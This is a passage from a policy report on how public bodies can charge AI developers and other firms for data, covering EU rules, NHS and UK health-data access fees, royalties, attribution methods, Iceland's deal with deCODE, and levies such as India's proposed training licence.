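The article does not say that the five firms would split the €10.5 million. The neighbouring paragraphs, on libraries and on bodies that must earn income, cap a body's total income at its total costs plus a reasonable return, but Article 32q(6) has no such cap. A court service that billed each firm the full €10.5 million would probably fail the test of proportionality, but lawyers could argue about any amount between that and a split charge. The charge also depends on the state's costs, not on what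 a firm earns from the data, so a public body would gain nothing extra if the judgments helped a firm build a hugely profitable legal model.

Much of the most useful material would stay free for everyone, which narrows the exception. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would keep publicly funded research data and "high-value datasets" free of charge, in a paragraph directly after Article 32q(6). Under the present directive, the high-value categories are maps, earth observation and environment, weather, statistics, company registers and transport. Google would still get these datasets for free, with some exceptions, such as for museums and certain publicly owned companies.

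A separate article, 32y, covers data that a public body can't publish for reasons such as privacy or commercial confidentiality. Ordinary users pay fees limited to necessary costs, which can include anonymisation and the upkeep of a secure environment. Public bodies may offer start-ups and researchers a discount or free access. Very large firms could again pay towards the cost of collecting and producing the data, plus a return. The power to charge these firms more may prove more useful here than for open data, since they can't get a free copy elsewhere.

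European public bodies also generally cannot sell exclusive rights to their data. Developers would pay more for exclusivity, but it would risk the kind of harm that Williams found. The main exception is for digitising culture. A company may scan a library's books in return for exclusive use of the scans, usually for no more than ten years, and must give the library a free copy. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation, reports that these agreements often run past ten years without further scrutiny. COMMUNIA wants the Omnibus to forbid renewing them after ten years.

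### Charges without special licences

Open Future supports the higher charges for the largest firms but opposes the special licence conditions. It regards charging as an accepted part of open data policy and thinks the higher fees can correct the imbalance without weakening openness for anyone else. In its view, special licences add complexity and legal risk and are not needed to collect the fees.

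COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, agrees about the licences but is more cautious about the charges. It accepts that very large firms may owe more, but fears that the power to charge them will tempt public bodies to write licences that treat large firms differently. An open licence is usually defined as one that lets anyone use the material for any purpose. Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, accepts only a few standard licences, and the database Wikidata accepts only material with no conditions. A dataset whose licence singled out large firms could not go into either. If each agency wrote its own terms, people might also be unable to combine datasets lawfully. COMMUNIA would rather public bodies charge for a service, for instance by setting different terms for gatekeepers that use an API, a channel through which software requests data automatically.

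Free copies make that solution difficult. If the court service's judgments remain under an open licence, a start-up can download them for free and lawfully pass them to the largest company in the world. Article 32q(6) refers to charges for reuse, but a firm with an ordinary open licence already has permission to reuse the judgments. The court service can therefore sell only the convenience of an official feed. If the firm could assemble its own copy for €30,000, it would pay about that much for the feed, whatever the published tariff.

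Convenient access is valuable when data go out of date quickly. Wikimedia Enterprise, for example, sells Google and others a fast, reliable supply of articles that anyone may copy for free. Charging for convenience suits training poorly, because a developer needs only one copy. A licence could forbid small users to pass the data to large firms, but Wikimedia's projects could not use data with that restriction. For data that are already public, a state can probably offer fully open licences or charge substantial training fees, but it would struggle to do both.

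The choice between the articles also determines whether the state can ask for anything besides money, because Article 32q(6) covers only charges. According to the Commission's explanatory text, special conditions under Article 32r(4) could also concern "the purposes of re-use", so a duty on how a developer trains or uses a model would have to be based on that article. The duty would still need a public interest justification, and a safety condition would fit poorly with a power whose stated aim is fair competition.

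### Where the law stands

The Council of the EU's June draft, a proposed common position for member states' governments, kept both articles. It extended the power to set special conditions to public undertakings, meaning companies under public control. It also said that member states could specify further what counts as a very large enterprise. Czechia objected, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), that separate national definitions would prevent the law from working the same way everywhere. The objection seems right, because a developer could be classed as very large in France but not in Czechia, and would then have a reason to collect its data in Czechia.

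Governments did not adopt the draft in June. It came off the agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement from the Czech technology association AAVIT. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The disputes Rudl describes were about cookies and personal data, and the treatment of large users of open data was a minor issue by comparison.

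The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) proposed in June to make open licences the default while keeping special conditions for very large firms. Those conditions could require a firm to contribute "financially or otherwise" to the upkeep and enrichment of the data infrastructure, as long as this did not harm researchers, non-commercial users or open knowledge projects. A non-financial contribution could be a cleaned version of the data, which might be worth more to a small agency than a fee. The draft did not change Article 32q(6). ΕΕΛΛΑΚ calls the compromise contradictory, because a licence cannot be open to all and carry special terms for some.

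The Legal Affairs Committee only advises. The committees for industry and civil liberties lead on the file, and their members tabled more than 1,800 amendments. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that Socialists, liberals, Greens and the Left all proposed deleting Article 32r(4). The centre-right European People's Party would keep it but confine it to higher charges. If either proposal passes, Parliament will enter negotiations seeking higher charges for the largest firms but no other special terms, which is close to what Open Future proposed.

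Parliament and the Council cannot begin negotiating until Parliament has a position, which it expects to have in February 2027, according to Rudl. National leaders had asked for a final agreement by the end of 2026. Under the Council's June draft, the new rules on public data would not apply until 18 months after the law is published, so even with a very quick deal, public bodies could not charge gatekeepers higher fees before the second half of 2028.

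## Licences and access fees

Health bodies in Britain already charge companies for access to patient records, and they need no new law to do so. Prices vary widely from one body to another. Most of the charges are for work done on the data rather than for the information itself.

### From application to invoice

A start-up that wants to fine-tune a scan-reading model on records from Barts Health, a group of NHS hospitals in east London, would face charges at most stages of the process, according to the group's *Prices and packages*.

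The start-up can first send an outline, and the trust will comment on it for free. The full request costs £2,000 to process, plus £1,000 for each further organisation it names, and a data access committee decides whether to approve it. This usually takes up to two months once the outside ethics checks are complete.

Staff then build the dataset by finding the right patients, extracting their scans, removing names and linking each scan to the diagnosis that followed, which gives the model a correct answer to learn from. Barts charges £500 a day for this kind of custom work.

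The start-up works on the data in the trust's secure environment, where a workspace costs £1,500 a year for one user, plus £500 for each extra user. It pays separately for computing, at Microsoft's Azure cloud rates. A machine with one H100, a chip widely used for training AI, costs £4,681 a month, and storage costs about £120 a month per terabyte. If Barts has to pay Microsoft and pass the bill on, it adds 10%.

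With 20 days of staff time and three months on the H100, the invoice might be:

| Item | Charge |
|---|---|
| Full request from one organisation | £2,000 |
| Workspace with three users for a year | £2,500 |
| 20 days of staff time | £10,000 |
| One H100 machine for three months | £14,043 |
| Ten terabytes of storage for a year | £14,400 |
| Handling charge on the computing | £2,844 |
| Total before VAT | £45,787 |

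About 62% of this money goes to Microsoft. Barts keeps a little over £17,000 and has to pay its staff out of that. The trust also charges separately for the data's value to the project, and its commercial team negotiates that amount case by case. A start-up can therefore estimate the rest of its bill but not this charge, which could be the largest part.

The list has no separate line for output checking, the review of anything a user wants to take out. Melanie Ivarsson, the chief executive of HDRS, called this "a very manual process" in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry. She would like to test whether software can do it. A table of averages is quick to check, but a trained model presumably takes much longer, so a flat workspace fee may undercharge AI developers at the expense of everyone else.

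The start-up might also need national records, for example to find out which patients later went to another hospital or died. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges* covers an older service that still sends extracts to approved customers. NHS England says it charges for its work, not for the data, and the tariff has no higher rate for companies. Since April 2026 a new application has cost £1,431. Linking a dataset to the customer's list of patients costs £2,862, and each year of each dataset costs £445.

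In one of NHS England's worked examples, a customer receives a single delivery of 21 years of admissions, outpatient and emergency records, with death registrations. The bill is £38,899, of which £28,035 is the annual charge for the three hospital datasets. In another, a customer receives seven datasets every quarter for three years and pays £205,485. Two-thirds of that is for linkage, because NHS England charges for four linkages again at each of the 12 deliveries. (This example also prices the datasets at £586 each and not at the listed £445, which adds £11,844. It looks like a mistake.)

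These linkage fees pay for repeating an established procedure, and building a link for the first time can cost far more. The eleven projects that HDRS announced in December 2026 will receive an average of about £650,000 each, and one of them will join 750,000 NHS heart scans to the patients' other health records. The comparison is only rough because the grants pay for research as well as linking.

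### Cost, value and the four principles

Barts charges separately for cost and for value, and hospitals elsewhere in England are being encouraged to think about pricing in the same way. Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026) write in *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS* that in mid-2025 there was no published guidance on identifying and costing all the work that a commercial request involves. They feared that hospitals would underestimate that work, undervalue their data, or take inconsistent approaches that weakened the position of the whole NHS.

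Guidance from staff at nine NHS organisations in the Northern Health Science Alliance defines cost as technical, governance, infrastructure and staff effort. Value also includes what else a hospital contributes, namely data that nobody else has, clinical expertise and the public's trust. In the price formula given earlier, cost is the least the state should accept, and value is the reason a developer might pay more.

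Olajide and colleagues deliberately set no prices or commercial terms. A hospital that follows their guidance should at least avoid losing money on a project, but it still has to bargain alone over the value of its data.

The national policy on value is in NHS England's *Value Sharing Framework for NHS data partnerships* (2023). It has four principles:

1. The cost of access should not prevent good uses of data.
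2. The NHS will always charge a fee, and should seek to recover its costs, including a share of overheads.
3. The charge should depend on how the customer uses the data, and on the type of data, but not on what kind of organisation the customer is.
4. The NHS should receive a fair share of the value created, in proportion to what it contributed.

The principles are compulsory in the NHS's national and regional secure environments, and strongly recommended for a hospital's own deals.

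Under the framework's third principle, a university could owe more than a drug company if the university is developing a diagnostic test it hopes to sell and the company is checking an old medicine for side effects. If the university's project starts without a commercial aim, the agreement can include a "consent to commercialise" clause, so that the two sides negotiate a share when a product appears.

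Charging by use works best when a project has one use. A developer who trains a general medical model on NHS records may not know which products will come out of it, and some may belong to other companies that build on the model. The NHS would then have to guess the uses at the start or rely on finding out about them later.

The first two principles can also conflict. If access costs the NHS £40,000 to provide and a worthwhile charity project can afford only £10,000, charging the full cost prevents a good use, and charging £10,000 leaves the NHS £30,000 short. NHS England does not say which principle should take priority, but its *Practical applications of the Value Sharing Framework* (2023) emphasises keeping access affordable. Prices in the secure environments are mainly meant to recover costs, and royalties are likely in only a minority of deals.

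NHS England tested the principles on the public before publishing them, through a survey of 2,000 people and three workshops. About 70% of survey respondents thought it appropriate for the NHS to recover its costs, and 7% did not. Workshop participants thought it fair to charge different prices for commercial and non-commercial use, which matches the third principle. Some also argued that companies with large potential profits could afford to pay more, which would support charging by customer, a practice the framework discourages.

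### What other services charge

Several of the best-established data services charge different prices to different types of customer. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which belongs to Britain's medicines regulator, supplies de-identified records from family doctors. It is not-for-profit and has to recover its costs from licence fees. Its multi-study licence gives an organisation a year of access for any number of permitted studies. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access* (2020) put the price at £150,000 to £330,000 for commercial users and £75,000 for non-commercial users.

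The academic price seems to have risen little since. Aston University bought a licence for £82,500, according to Stotles' *Multi study license for CPRD*, a copy of a procurement notice. The official notice on Find a Tender dates from July 2026. If the two licences are alike, the price rose 10% in six years, much less than inflation.

OPCRD, a smaller database of family doctors' records that is not run by the state, charges in a similar way. Its *Licencing Options* lists a price of £66,000 for one commercial study of up to 600,000 patients and £15,000 to £30,000 for a non-commercial one, plus a fee for preparing the dataset.

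UK Biobank is much cheaper. It has long charged between £3,000 and £9,000 for three years' access, depending on the types of data, with computing on top. Companies pay the same as universities. It can afford this because charities and public funders paid to recruit the volunteers and collect the data, and because some companies have paid for gene sequencing. The American drug company Regeneron and five others began funding the sequencing in 2018, with the five committing $10 million each. In return, they got exclusive use of the results for up to a year. An NHS hospital could not easily copy that arrangement, since government policy is that NHS organisations should not sign exclusive deals.

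| Service | Non-commercial | Commercial | What the fee buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRD, 2020 | £75,000 | £150,000–£330,000 | One year, unlimited permitted studies |
| OPCRD | £15,000–£30,000 | £66,000 | One study, up to 600,000 patients |
| UK Biobank | £3,000–£9,000 | £3,000–£9,000 | Three years, one project |
| Barts Health | From £3,500, plus computing and a value charge | Same | One year, one project |

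The fees in the table buy different things, so the table is more useful for comparing pricing methods than prices. A drug company that runs 20 studies a year under a £330,000 CPRD licence pays £16,500 per study. A small firm that needs one study would pay at least £150,000 for the same kind of licence. Subscriptions therefore favour heavy users, which are mostly large organisations. CPRD also sells single-study licences, and since December 2018 it has offered a reduced multi-study price to small firms without larger affiliates. It later disclosed that only two firms had qualified. The affiliate rule stops large companies from getting the reduced price through a subsidiary, but it probably also excludes some start-ups with a big corporate investor.

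Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds NHS patients' genomes, charges companies for membership but has generally let academics join its research network for free. Rhode Island likewise sets separate academic and commercial prices for its database of health insurance claims.

Finland's data permit authority, Findata, has based its permit fee on the applicant's location. Its first tariff, from 2020, charged applicants in the European Economic Area €1,000 for a permit decision and others €3,000. Findata also charged by the hour for combining and de-identifying records, and customers paid separately for the secure environment. The permit was a small part of the bill for a large study, and Finnish researchers have complained that the whole system made work with health registers slower and more expensive.

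The European Health Data Space regulation makes some of these choices for every EU member state. Most of its research rules apply from March 2029. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available and must not restrict competition. They can include compensation for the hospital or other body that prepared the data. Member states may reduce fees for certain users located in the EU, such as public bodies, university researchers and microenterprises. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff, so a start-up with a dozen employees could not count on a discount. Unlike the NHS's fourth principle, the regulation allows no charge for the data's commercial value.

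### What the drug industry wants

Drug companies are among the largest users of NHS records, and they are willing to pay. *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026), published in August by the ABPI, the industry's British trade association, asks the service for cost-recovery prices that companies can look up in advance. It also proposes subscriptions for regular users and separate agreements for riskier projects. Industry would pay "commercially competitive" rates, and academics and other non-commercial researchers would have subsidised access.

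This is the opposite of NHS England's third principle, because the price would depend on who the customer is. Companies want this system even though they would pay more than universities, perhaps because they care more about knowing the price than about small differences in it. A company can budget for a study a year ahead if the tariff is published, but not if it has to negotiate the "value of the data" with a hospital like Barts.

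ABPI also does not say whether companies or the Treasury should cover the shortfall if universities pay less than full cost. Suppose a service costs £1 million a year and is used equally by ten companies and ten university groups. Full cost recovery means each pays £50,000. If the universities pay only £20,000 each, the shortfall is £300,000. If the companies cover it, they pay £80,000 each, which is more than the cost of their own access. If the Treasury covers it, the service no longer recovers its full costs from fees.

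It also proposes that part of the fee go to the hospitals and family doctors who supply the data. They bear the cost of preparing records for research and get little back, so they put other work first. This is a good argument, but paying them adds to the costs that users have to cover.

The industry complains more about delays than about price. Companies expect a decision on access within 30 days and the data 12 days after that. Some researchers have reported waiting two and a half years from setting up a project to getting data. According to ABPI, NHS England and its predecessor went more than three years without the capacity to link hospital records for CPRD, despite a contract to do so. During that time, companies could not study patients across family doctors and hospitals. ABPI is lobbying for its members, but fees too low to pay for enough staff could plausibly cause such delays.

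### How HDRS will have to charge

The government has committed £500 million to HDRS, and the research charity Wellcome is adding up to £100 million, but HDRS's leaders intend it to support itself eventually. On 2 June 2026 Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that HDRS's charges would cover the full cost of delivering the service. Nicola Blackwood, the chair of HDRS, explained that because it is a government-owned company, it must follow the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, and the laws on subsidies and procurement. UK Biobank has more freedom because it is an independent charity.

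When asked whether prices would differ for large companies, small companies and academics, Ivarsson made no commitment but cited Genomics England as a successful example. Blackwood said they had made no decisions and were also considering intellectual property rights. The board will choose the commercial model, and the health department and the Treasury must agree to it.

The model was due to go into a business case towards the end of 2026. A year earlier, the health minister Gillian Merron said in a parliamentary answer that officials had consulted 19 commercial organisations about possible models and would leave the decision to HDRS's leaders (Parallel Parliament, *Health Data Research Service*, 2025). HDRS launched in July 2026 (BioCentury, *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data*, 2026), but by early December it did not appear to have published a tariff or a commercial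 model.

Much will depend on how "full cost" is defined. Under *Managing Public Money*, it normally includes overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital. If officials treated the government's £500 million as an asset and wrote it off over ten years, that alone would add £50 million a year. To cover this, HDRS would need about 150 companies paying CPRD's top price of £330,000. HDRS will probably not have to recover all of its start-up money this way, since much of it pays for research and existing services. Even so, only a limited number of companies will pay that much for health records, so HDRS could take a long time to become self-sustaining.

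According to Research Data Scotland's *Changes to prices for accessing Scottish datasets*, charges for Scotland's national secure environment used to cover the direct cost of staff but not the technical infrastructure, which large grants paid for. When those grants ended, the service had to introduce prices under which every project contributes to the whole cost. A researcher whose budget was fixed by an earlier research grant may have had no way to pay the difference.

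### Discounts for small and British firms

The peers repeatedly asked whether small or British firms could pay less. Ivarsson answered that HDRS would follow the government's rules. Those rules allow more discounting than this answer might suggest, but they make some discounts much easier to offer than others.

*Managing Public Money* sets full cost recovery as the standard approach. Customers should generally pay the same price for the same service, but prices can differ when the cost of supply differs. A small firm that needs one dataset, two users and a month of computing can therefore pay less than a drug company that needs everything, without anyone having to approve a discount. Charging below cost is also possible if ministers agree and someone funds the shortfall. Where a public body competes with private firms, the rules favour a market price, which could be above cost. In principle,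 HDRS could therefore make a profit on some commercial services.

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies when a public body gives particular businesses better terms than they could expect on the market, in a way that could affect competition or trade. It would probably apply to a cheap licence for small firms. Such a licence can still be legal, but the public body has to show that the discount serves a public purpose, such as correcting a market failure, and is no larger than necessary. The single price that drove out forty small firms in the earlier break-even example is one such failure.

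Small subsidies are exempt from most of this paperwork. A business can receive up to £315,000 of what the Act calls minimal financial assistance from all public bodies combined over three financial years, an average of £105,000 a year. If HDRS charged a small firm £150,000 a year while others paid £330,000, and the whole difference counted as a subsidy, the firm would receive £540,000 over three years and exceed the limit.

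Academic discounts are easier to offer under the Act, which covers only organisations engaged in economic activity. A university doing non-commercial research is usually not one. It is therefore legally simpler to give a discount to a well-funded university than to a start-up with five staff, which may need it more. HDRS would still have to fund either discount.

A discount for British firms is the hardest to justify. Nationality, unlike size, is not a reasonable guide to which firms a high price will exclude, and a price based on ownership could breach Britain's trade agreements. The Act also bans subsidies that depend on using British goods or services in place of imported ones. HDRS could more safely offer better terms for research that benefits NHS patients, or for trials in Britain, whoever owns the company.

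The Procurement Act 2023 governs what public bodies buy, so it is less relevant to ordinary access fees. However, it could apply if a company received data in exchange for building software that the NHS would otherwise have bought.

### Fees for digitised collections

The planned Creative Content Exchange would be a similar single route for museums, libraries and archives, which may charge more than marginal cost. The government announced it in June 2025 as a trusted marketplace for buying, selling and licensing digitised cultural and creative assets.

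These institutions may have little to sell, however, because they often do not own the copyright in what they hold. Photographing a page whose copyright has expired does not normally create a new copyright, because the Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that copyright requires an author's own creative choices. An archive can still charge for a high-quality file that nobody else has, and can use a contract to restrict what the first buyer does with it.

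The prices developers have paid elsewhere are not encouraging either. At Freepik's 3 cents an image, a museum that licensed a million photographs of its collection would receive $30,000, which is unlikely to cover the cost of taking them. Rare manuscripts with expert transcriptions should be worth much more per item, because developers can use the transcriptions to train models to read old handwriting.

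For this reason the exchange may be most useful to small institutions that want to pool their collections. A single county record office has too few parish registers to interest an AI developer and nobody on its staff to negotiate a contract. A hundred offices using a standard licence could together offer a valuable dataset. The fee would help pay for scanning more registers, which historians could also use.

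### Whom fees shut out

The fees in these tariffs are too small to shut out a large AI developer or drug company. CPRD's top price is far below the salary bill of a single large research team. CPRD is also the clearest sign that fees can support a good service, because its customers return each year for new records and run many studies on them. According to Find a Tender, the regulator that owns CPRD has tendered a contract worth an estimated £7.5 million for CPRD's secure environment. About 23 commercial licences at £330,000 would cover that, which seems within reach for a database the global drug industry relies on.

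It is hard to tell how many small firms the fees exclude. Ivarsson told the Lords that many small and medium-sized companies have not tried to get NHS data, because access takes so long, and often buy data abroad. Delay can cost these companies more than the licence. A start-up with five staff on £60,000 each spends £750,000 on salaries in two and a half years, more than twice CPRD's top price. Halving the fee would help such a firm much less than cutting the wait to two months.

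Access fees probably affect academics without a large grant the most. They cannot raise money from investors by promising a product, and a study of side effects in an unprofitable medicine, for example, may never produce income for anyone, even though it benefits patients and the NHS. Charging such a project the full cost of access saves the health budget a little money but risks losing a finding worth more.

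The case for full cost recovery is therefore strongest for repeat commercial users, and taxpayers have good reason to cover part of the cost for non-commercial research. The best arrangement for a small firm is probably to test its idea cheaply on a sample before paying for the whole dataset. Barts already comments on outline requests for free, and ABPI wants HDRS to offer synthetic data so that companies can check whether a study is feasible. A start-up would then risk a few thousand pounds on an idea that might fail, and pay the larger fee only when it had something to show its investors.

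## Royalties and levies on revenue

With a royalty, the developer pays little or nothing for the data at first, and the state later receives a percentage of sales. The two sides don't have to agree in advance on what the project is worth, because the royalty rises with sales and the developer owes nothing if the product fails. The hard part is deciding which sales count toward the royalty.

### What a royalty clause has to settle

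Suppose a company fine-tunes a scan-reading model on a hospital's records and agrees to pay 4% of sales, the rate that the British company Sensyne Health once promised to NHS hospitals. The contract first has to define which products the royalty covers. Covering everything the company ever makes would drive investors away, so the contract should name the model, its later versions and any model distilled from it by training on its outputs. Even this narrower scope becomes harder to defend over time, because the fifth version may owe very little to the hospital's records.

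The contract then has to define revenue. Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.32* reproduces a licence signed by deCODE, an Icelandic genetics company. The licence defines revenue as units shipped times the invoiced price, minus items such as trade discounts and rebates, and includes only arm's-length sales to "unaffiliated third parties". Without that limit, a company could sell the product to its own subsidiary for £1 and pay the royalty on that price. Revenue is harder to measure for software than for medicine. A manufacturer might include the scan-reading software free with a £1 million scanner, so the contract needs a rule for dividing the price between the two, or a minimum yearly payment.

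A royalty on a patented drug usually ends with the patent. Data have no expiry date, so the parties must choose one.

The company counts its own sales, so royalty contracts usually let the other side send in an independent accountant. The company often has to pay for the audit if it underpaid by more than about 5%. Tennison expects royalties to be hard to administer and enforce, and for small products she is surely right. An audit that costs £30,000 makes sense for a royalty of £2 million, but a 4% royalty on sales of £500,000 yields only £20,000.

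### Who bears the risk

Royalties are one of several ways to share in a product's success. *NHS data is valuable*, by Fontana and Ghafur, also lists milestone payments and profit shares. A milestone payment is a fixed sum due when a particular event happens, such as a regulator approving the product. A profit share is a percentage of what the company has left after its costs. The table compares what the state would receive in the year of approval under three hypothetical clauses.

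| Outcome | £2m milestone on approval | 4% of sales | 25% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator rejects the product | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Sales of £5m, no profit | £2m | £0.2m | £0 |
| Sales of £50m, no profit | £2m | £2m | £0 |
| Sales of £50m, profit of £8m | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| Sales of £500m, profit of £80m | £2m | £20m | £20m |

With a milestone payment, the state takes the risk that the product never reaches the market. A royalty adds the risk that nobody buys it, and a profit share adds the risk of high costs, including costs that the company controls. For example, a parent company can charge its subsidiary for management, loans and use of the brand until no profit remains. The developer takes the least risk with a profit share and the most with a milestone payment. In the third row, a company that has made no profit must still pay a £2 million royalty.

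Companies often combine these payments when they are the sellers. According to Bionity's *deCODE and Merck & Co., Inc. Form Broad Drug Development Alliance*, deCODE negotiated a one-time access fee, milestone payments as products reached the market, and royalties on their sales.

NHS England expects to use royalties mainly when companies prefer them, because it thinks they would discourage companies from many types of research. But most participants in its public workshops supported taking a share of product income. Royalties also have two drawbacks specific to public bodies. If the NHS buys £40 million of a product's £50 million sales, £1.6 million of a £2 million royalty comes from the NHS's own spending. If CPRD took royalties on medicines, the regulator that owns it would earn more by approving them.

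### What 4% is worth

A 4% royalty on £50 million of yearly sales brings in £2 million a year, but a medical product can take many years to reach those sales. At a discount rate of 8%, £2 million received eight years from now is worth about £1.1 million today (£2 million ÷ 1.08⁸).

If sales stayed at £50 million for ten years from then, the royalties would be worth a total of about £7.8 million today. If only one such project in four succeeds, the expected value falls to just under £2 million. On these assumptions, a hospital should value the royalty and £2 million now about equally, though one that needs a new scanner this year would sensibly take the cash.

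Royalties also add up when a company uses data from several suppliers. If five suppliers each have the same 4% clause, they take 20% of sales, or £10 million a year. A company with a profit of £8 million before royalties would lose £2 million. Lawyers call this royalty stacking, and the usual remedy is a cap on the total. With a cap of 8%, each supplier would get 1.6%, or £800,000. A single seller such as HDRS could avoid the problem by negotiating one royalty for the combined dataset and dividing it among the hospitals.

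### Tracing revenue to data

A model that reads scans gets its data from a few suppliers, while a general chatbot draws on thousands of sources. A subscriber who pays £20 a month may use the chatbot for computer code, letters and questions about housing benefit, and her bill does not show which sources she was paying for.

Data attribution methods estimate how much each part of the training data affected a model's output. The most direct method is to compare models trained with and without that part, which is practical for a small fine-tuned model. With five hospitals, a developer could train a version on each of the 31 possible combinations of their data and calculate each hospital's Shapley value exactly. If each run took two days on one H100 machine, the computing would cost about £9,500 at Barts Health's prices. Training involves some randomness, so small differences between hospitals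 would mean little, but the results should be good enough to divide a royalty.

Retraining a leading language model 31 times to calculate royalties is impractical, so general models need approximations. These improved a great deal in 2025, when Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC, a method that predicted the effect of removing small amounts of training data almost perfectly in tests on small models and on the fine-tuning of a medium-sized one. They noted that estimates from earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the true effects. But MAGIC needs at least about as much computing as a training run for each output it explains, and a chatbot produces billions of outputs.

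Other methods need less computation, but what they measure is less clear. Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages that most influenced the answers of a model with eight billion weights. Those passages were often not the ones that stated the relevant fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding the passages that did. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find training passages that match an answer word for word, but a match does not prove that the passage influenced the answer. A state designing a payment scheme would have to choose whether to pay the agency that published the benefit rule or whoever wrote the text from which the model learned to explain rules clearly.

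Jia and colleagues propose extrapolating from small models, which takes a manageable amount of computation but helps only in agreeing a price beforehand. It doesn't link a dataset to later revenue. All these methods also rely on the developer to run the calculation honestly, because the developer usually holds the only copy of the weights and the full training data.

Attribution is accurate enough to split payments among a few suppliers of a specialised model, but not yet among the suppliers of a general one. Better methods might not change much for most public bodies. If a developer with £10 billion in revenue set aside 4% for its data suppliers and divided it by volume of text, a department whose web pages made up a millionth of the training data would receive £400.

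### Iceland's bargain with deCODE

Iceland agreed to let the company deCODE use the medical records of nearly its whole population, about 285,000 people, in return for a share of the profits. In December 1998 its parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act, which deCODE's founder, Kári Stefánsson, had proposed. The Act let a private company combine those records in one database and use it for profit. deCODE received an exclusive twelve-year licence in January 2000.

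*At Least Give the Natives Glass Beads* (Potts, 2002) reports that deCODE would pay 70 million krónur a year, about $700,000, plus 6% of its pre-tax profits up to a further 70 million. The profit share would reach its cap at yearly profits of about $12 million, which limited the state's income to $1.4 million a year, or $5 per Icelander. deCODE hoped to earn $200 million over five years from a single research contract with the drug company Roche. After 2006 deCODE could also ask to reduce the fixed fee to 50 million krónur if it had no prospect of profit, so the state bore some of the risk of poor results even though its share of profits was capped.

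deCODE's larger payment was in kind. It had to build the database at its own expense and give it to the state when the licence ended. The estimated cost in the bill was 10.5 to 19.3 billion krónur, or $106 million to $194 million at the exchange rate Potts used. (The dollar figures in the article are a tenth of these, apparently by mistake.) The maximum fees over twelve years would have totalled only $17 million.

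The database was never built. deCODE needed a contract with each hospital or doctor to get records, and several doctors said they would refuse. IT World Canada's *Iceland’s database tussle* reported that it was still empty three years after the licence. In November 2003 the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled in *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003) that a young woman could keep her dead father's records out of the database. The judges accepted that nobody could realistically decode the encrypted identity numbers, but found that a person's age, home town, job and illness might be enough to identify them, and that the Act did too little to prevent this. The same reasoning applied to everyone else's records. *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* (Gertz, 2004) confirms that deCODE had not yet received any medical records.

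The profit share yielded nothing, because deCODE kept losing money and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. What happened to the fixed fee is less clear. Around the time of the licence, the health minister told parliament that public hospitals had received no money from deCODE for records or samples, according to Althingi's *Svar heilbrigðis- og tryggingamálaráðherra við fyrirspurn Ögmundar Jónassonar um greiðslur*. Bionity's *deCODE genetics Announces Full-year 2004 Financial Results* reports that in 2003 the company removed from its accounts $3.2 million in licence fees that it had recorded as owed. It doesn't name the licence, but the amount equals between three and five years of the database fee, depending on the exchange rate, so the state may never have received most of that fee.

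Iceland did gain jobs from deCODE, which employed about 600 people by 2002, but their research used blood samples from volunteers and did not need the database. The state had tied its income to the profits of a young research company that was likely to spend whatever it earned. A payment due on signing and royalties on deCODE's contracts with drug companies would have been a more reliable source of income.

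### Levies as an answer to untraceable use

A levy on, for example, every AI developer above a certain size avoids the need to trace how each one uses public data. West Germany set a precedent in copyright law in 1965, when it introduced a charge on recording equipment because nobody could count the songs that people taped at home. Collecting societies shared the money among rights holders.

Tennison expects levies to provide predictable revenue and to encourage the use of data. A levy encourages use because a firm that already owes it pays nothing extra to use another dataset. A levy can also raise money from a developer that has a free substitute and would pay nothing for a licence.

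Suppose Britain charged 0.5% of a developer's British AI revenue above £25 million. A company with £1.025 billion of such revenue would pay £5 million a year, and a start-up with £2 million would pay nothing. Britain's digital services tax has worked similarly since 2020. It takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, and exempts the first £25 million. The tax has led to threats of American tariffs, and a levy on mostly American AI developers could well do the same.

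### India's proposed training licence

India has a detailed proposal for a levy on AI training, although it concerns copyright works. A committee under the industry department, the DPIIT, published it in December 2025 as a working paper subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Developers could train on any copyright work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse but would receive royalties set by law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted, as the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains.

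A new non-profit body, CRCAT, would collect the money and pass it on to rights holders. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the payments would depend on developers' revenue and apply retrospectively. According to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025), a developer would owe nothing until it launched a commercial product, which would spare start-ups from paying during the research stage.

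The committee calls these payments royalties, but they work like a levy, since a developer's bill would not depend on which works its model was trained on. Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, asks whether the proposal is really a tax. Chandrashekaran, in *India AI copyright paper*, criticises the flat revenue share. A flat rate would take the same percentage from a company whose product depends on novels as from one that trains mostly on its own factory records. The tracing problem would also return when CRCAT divided the money among millions of authors.

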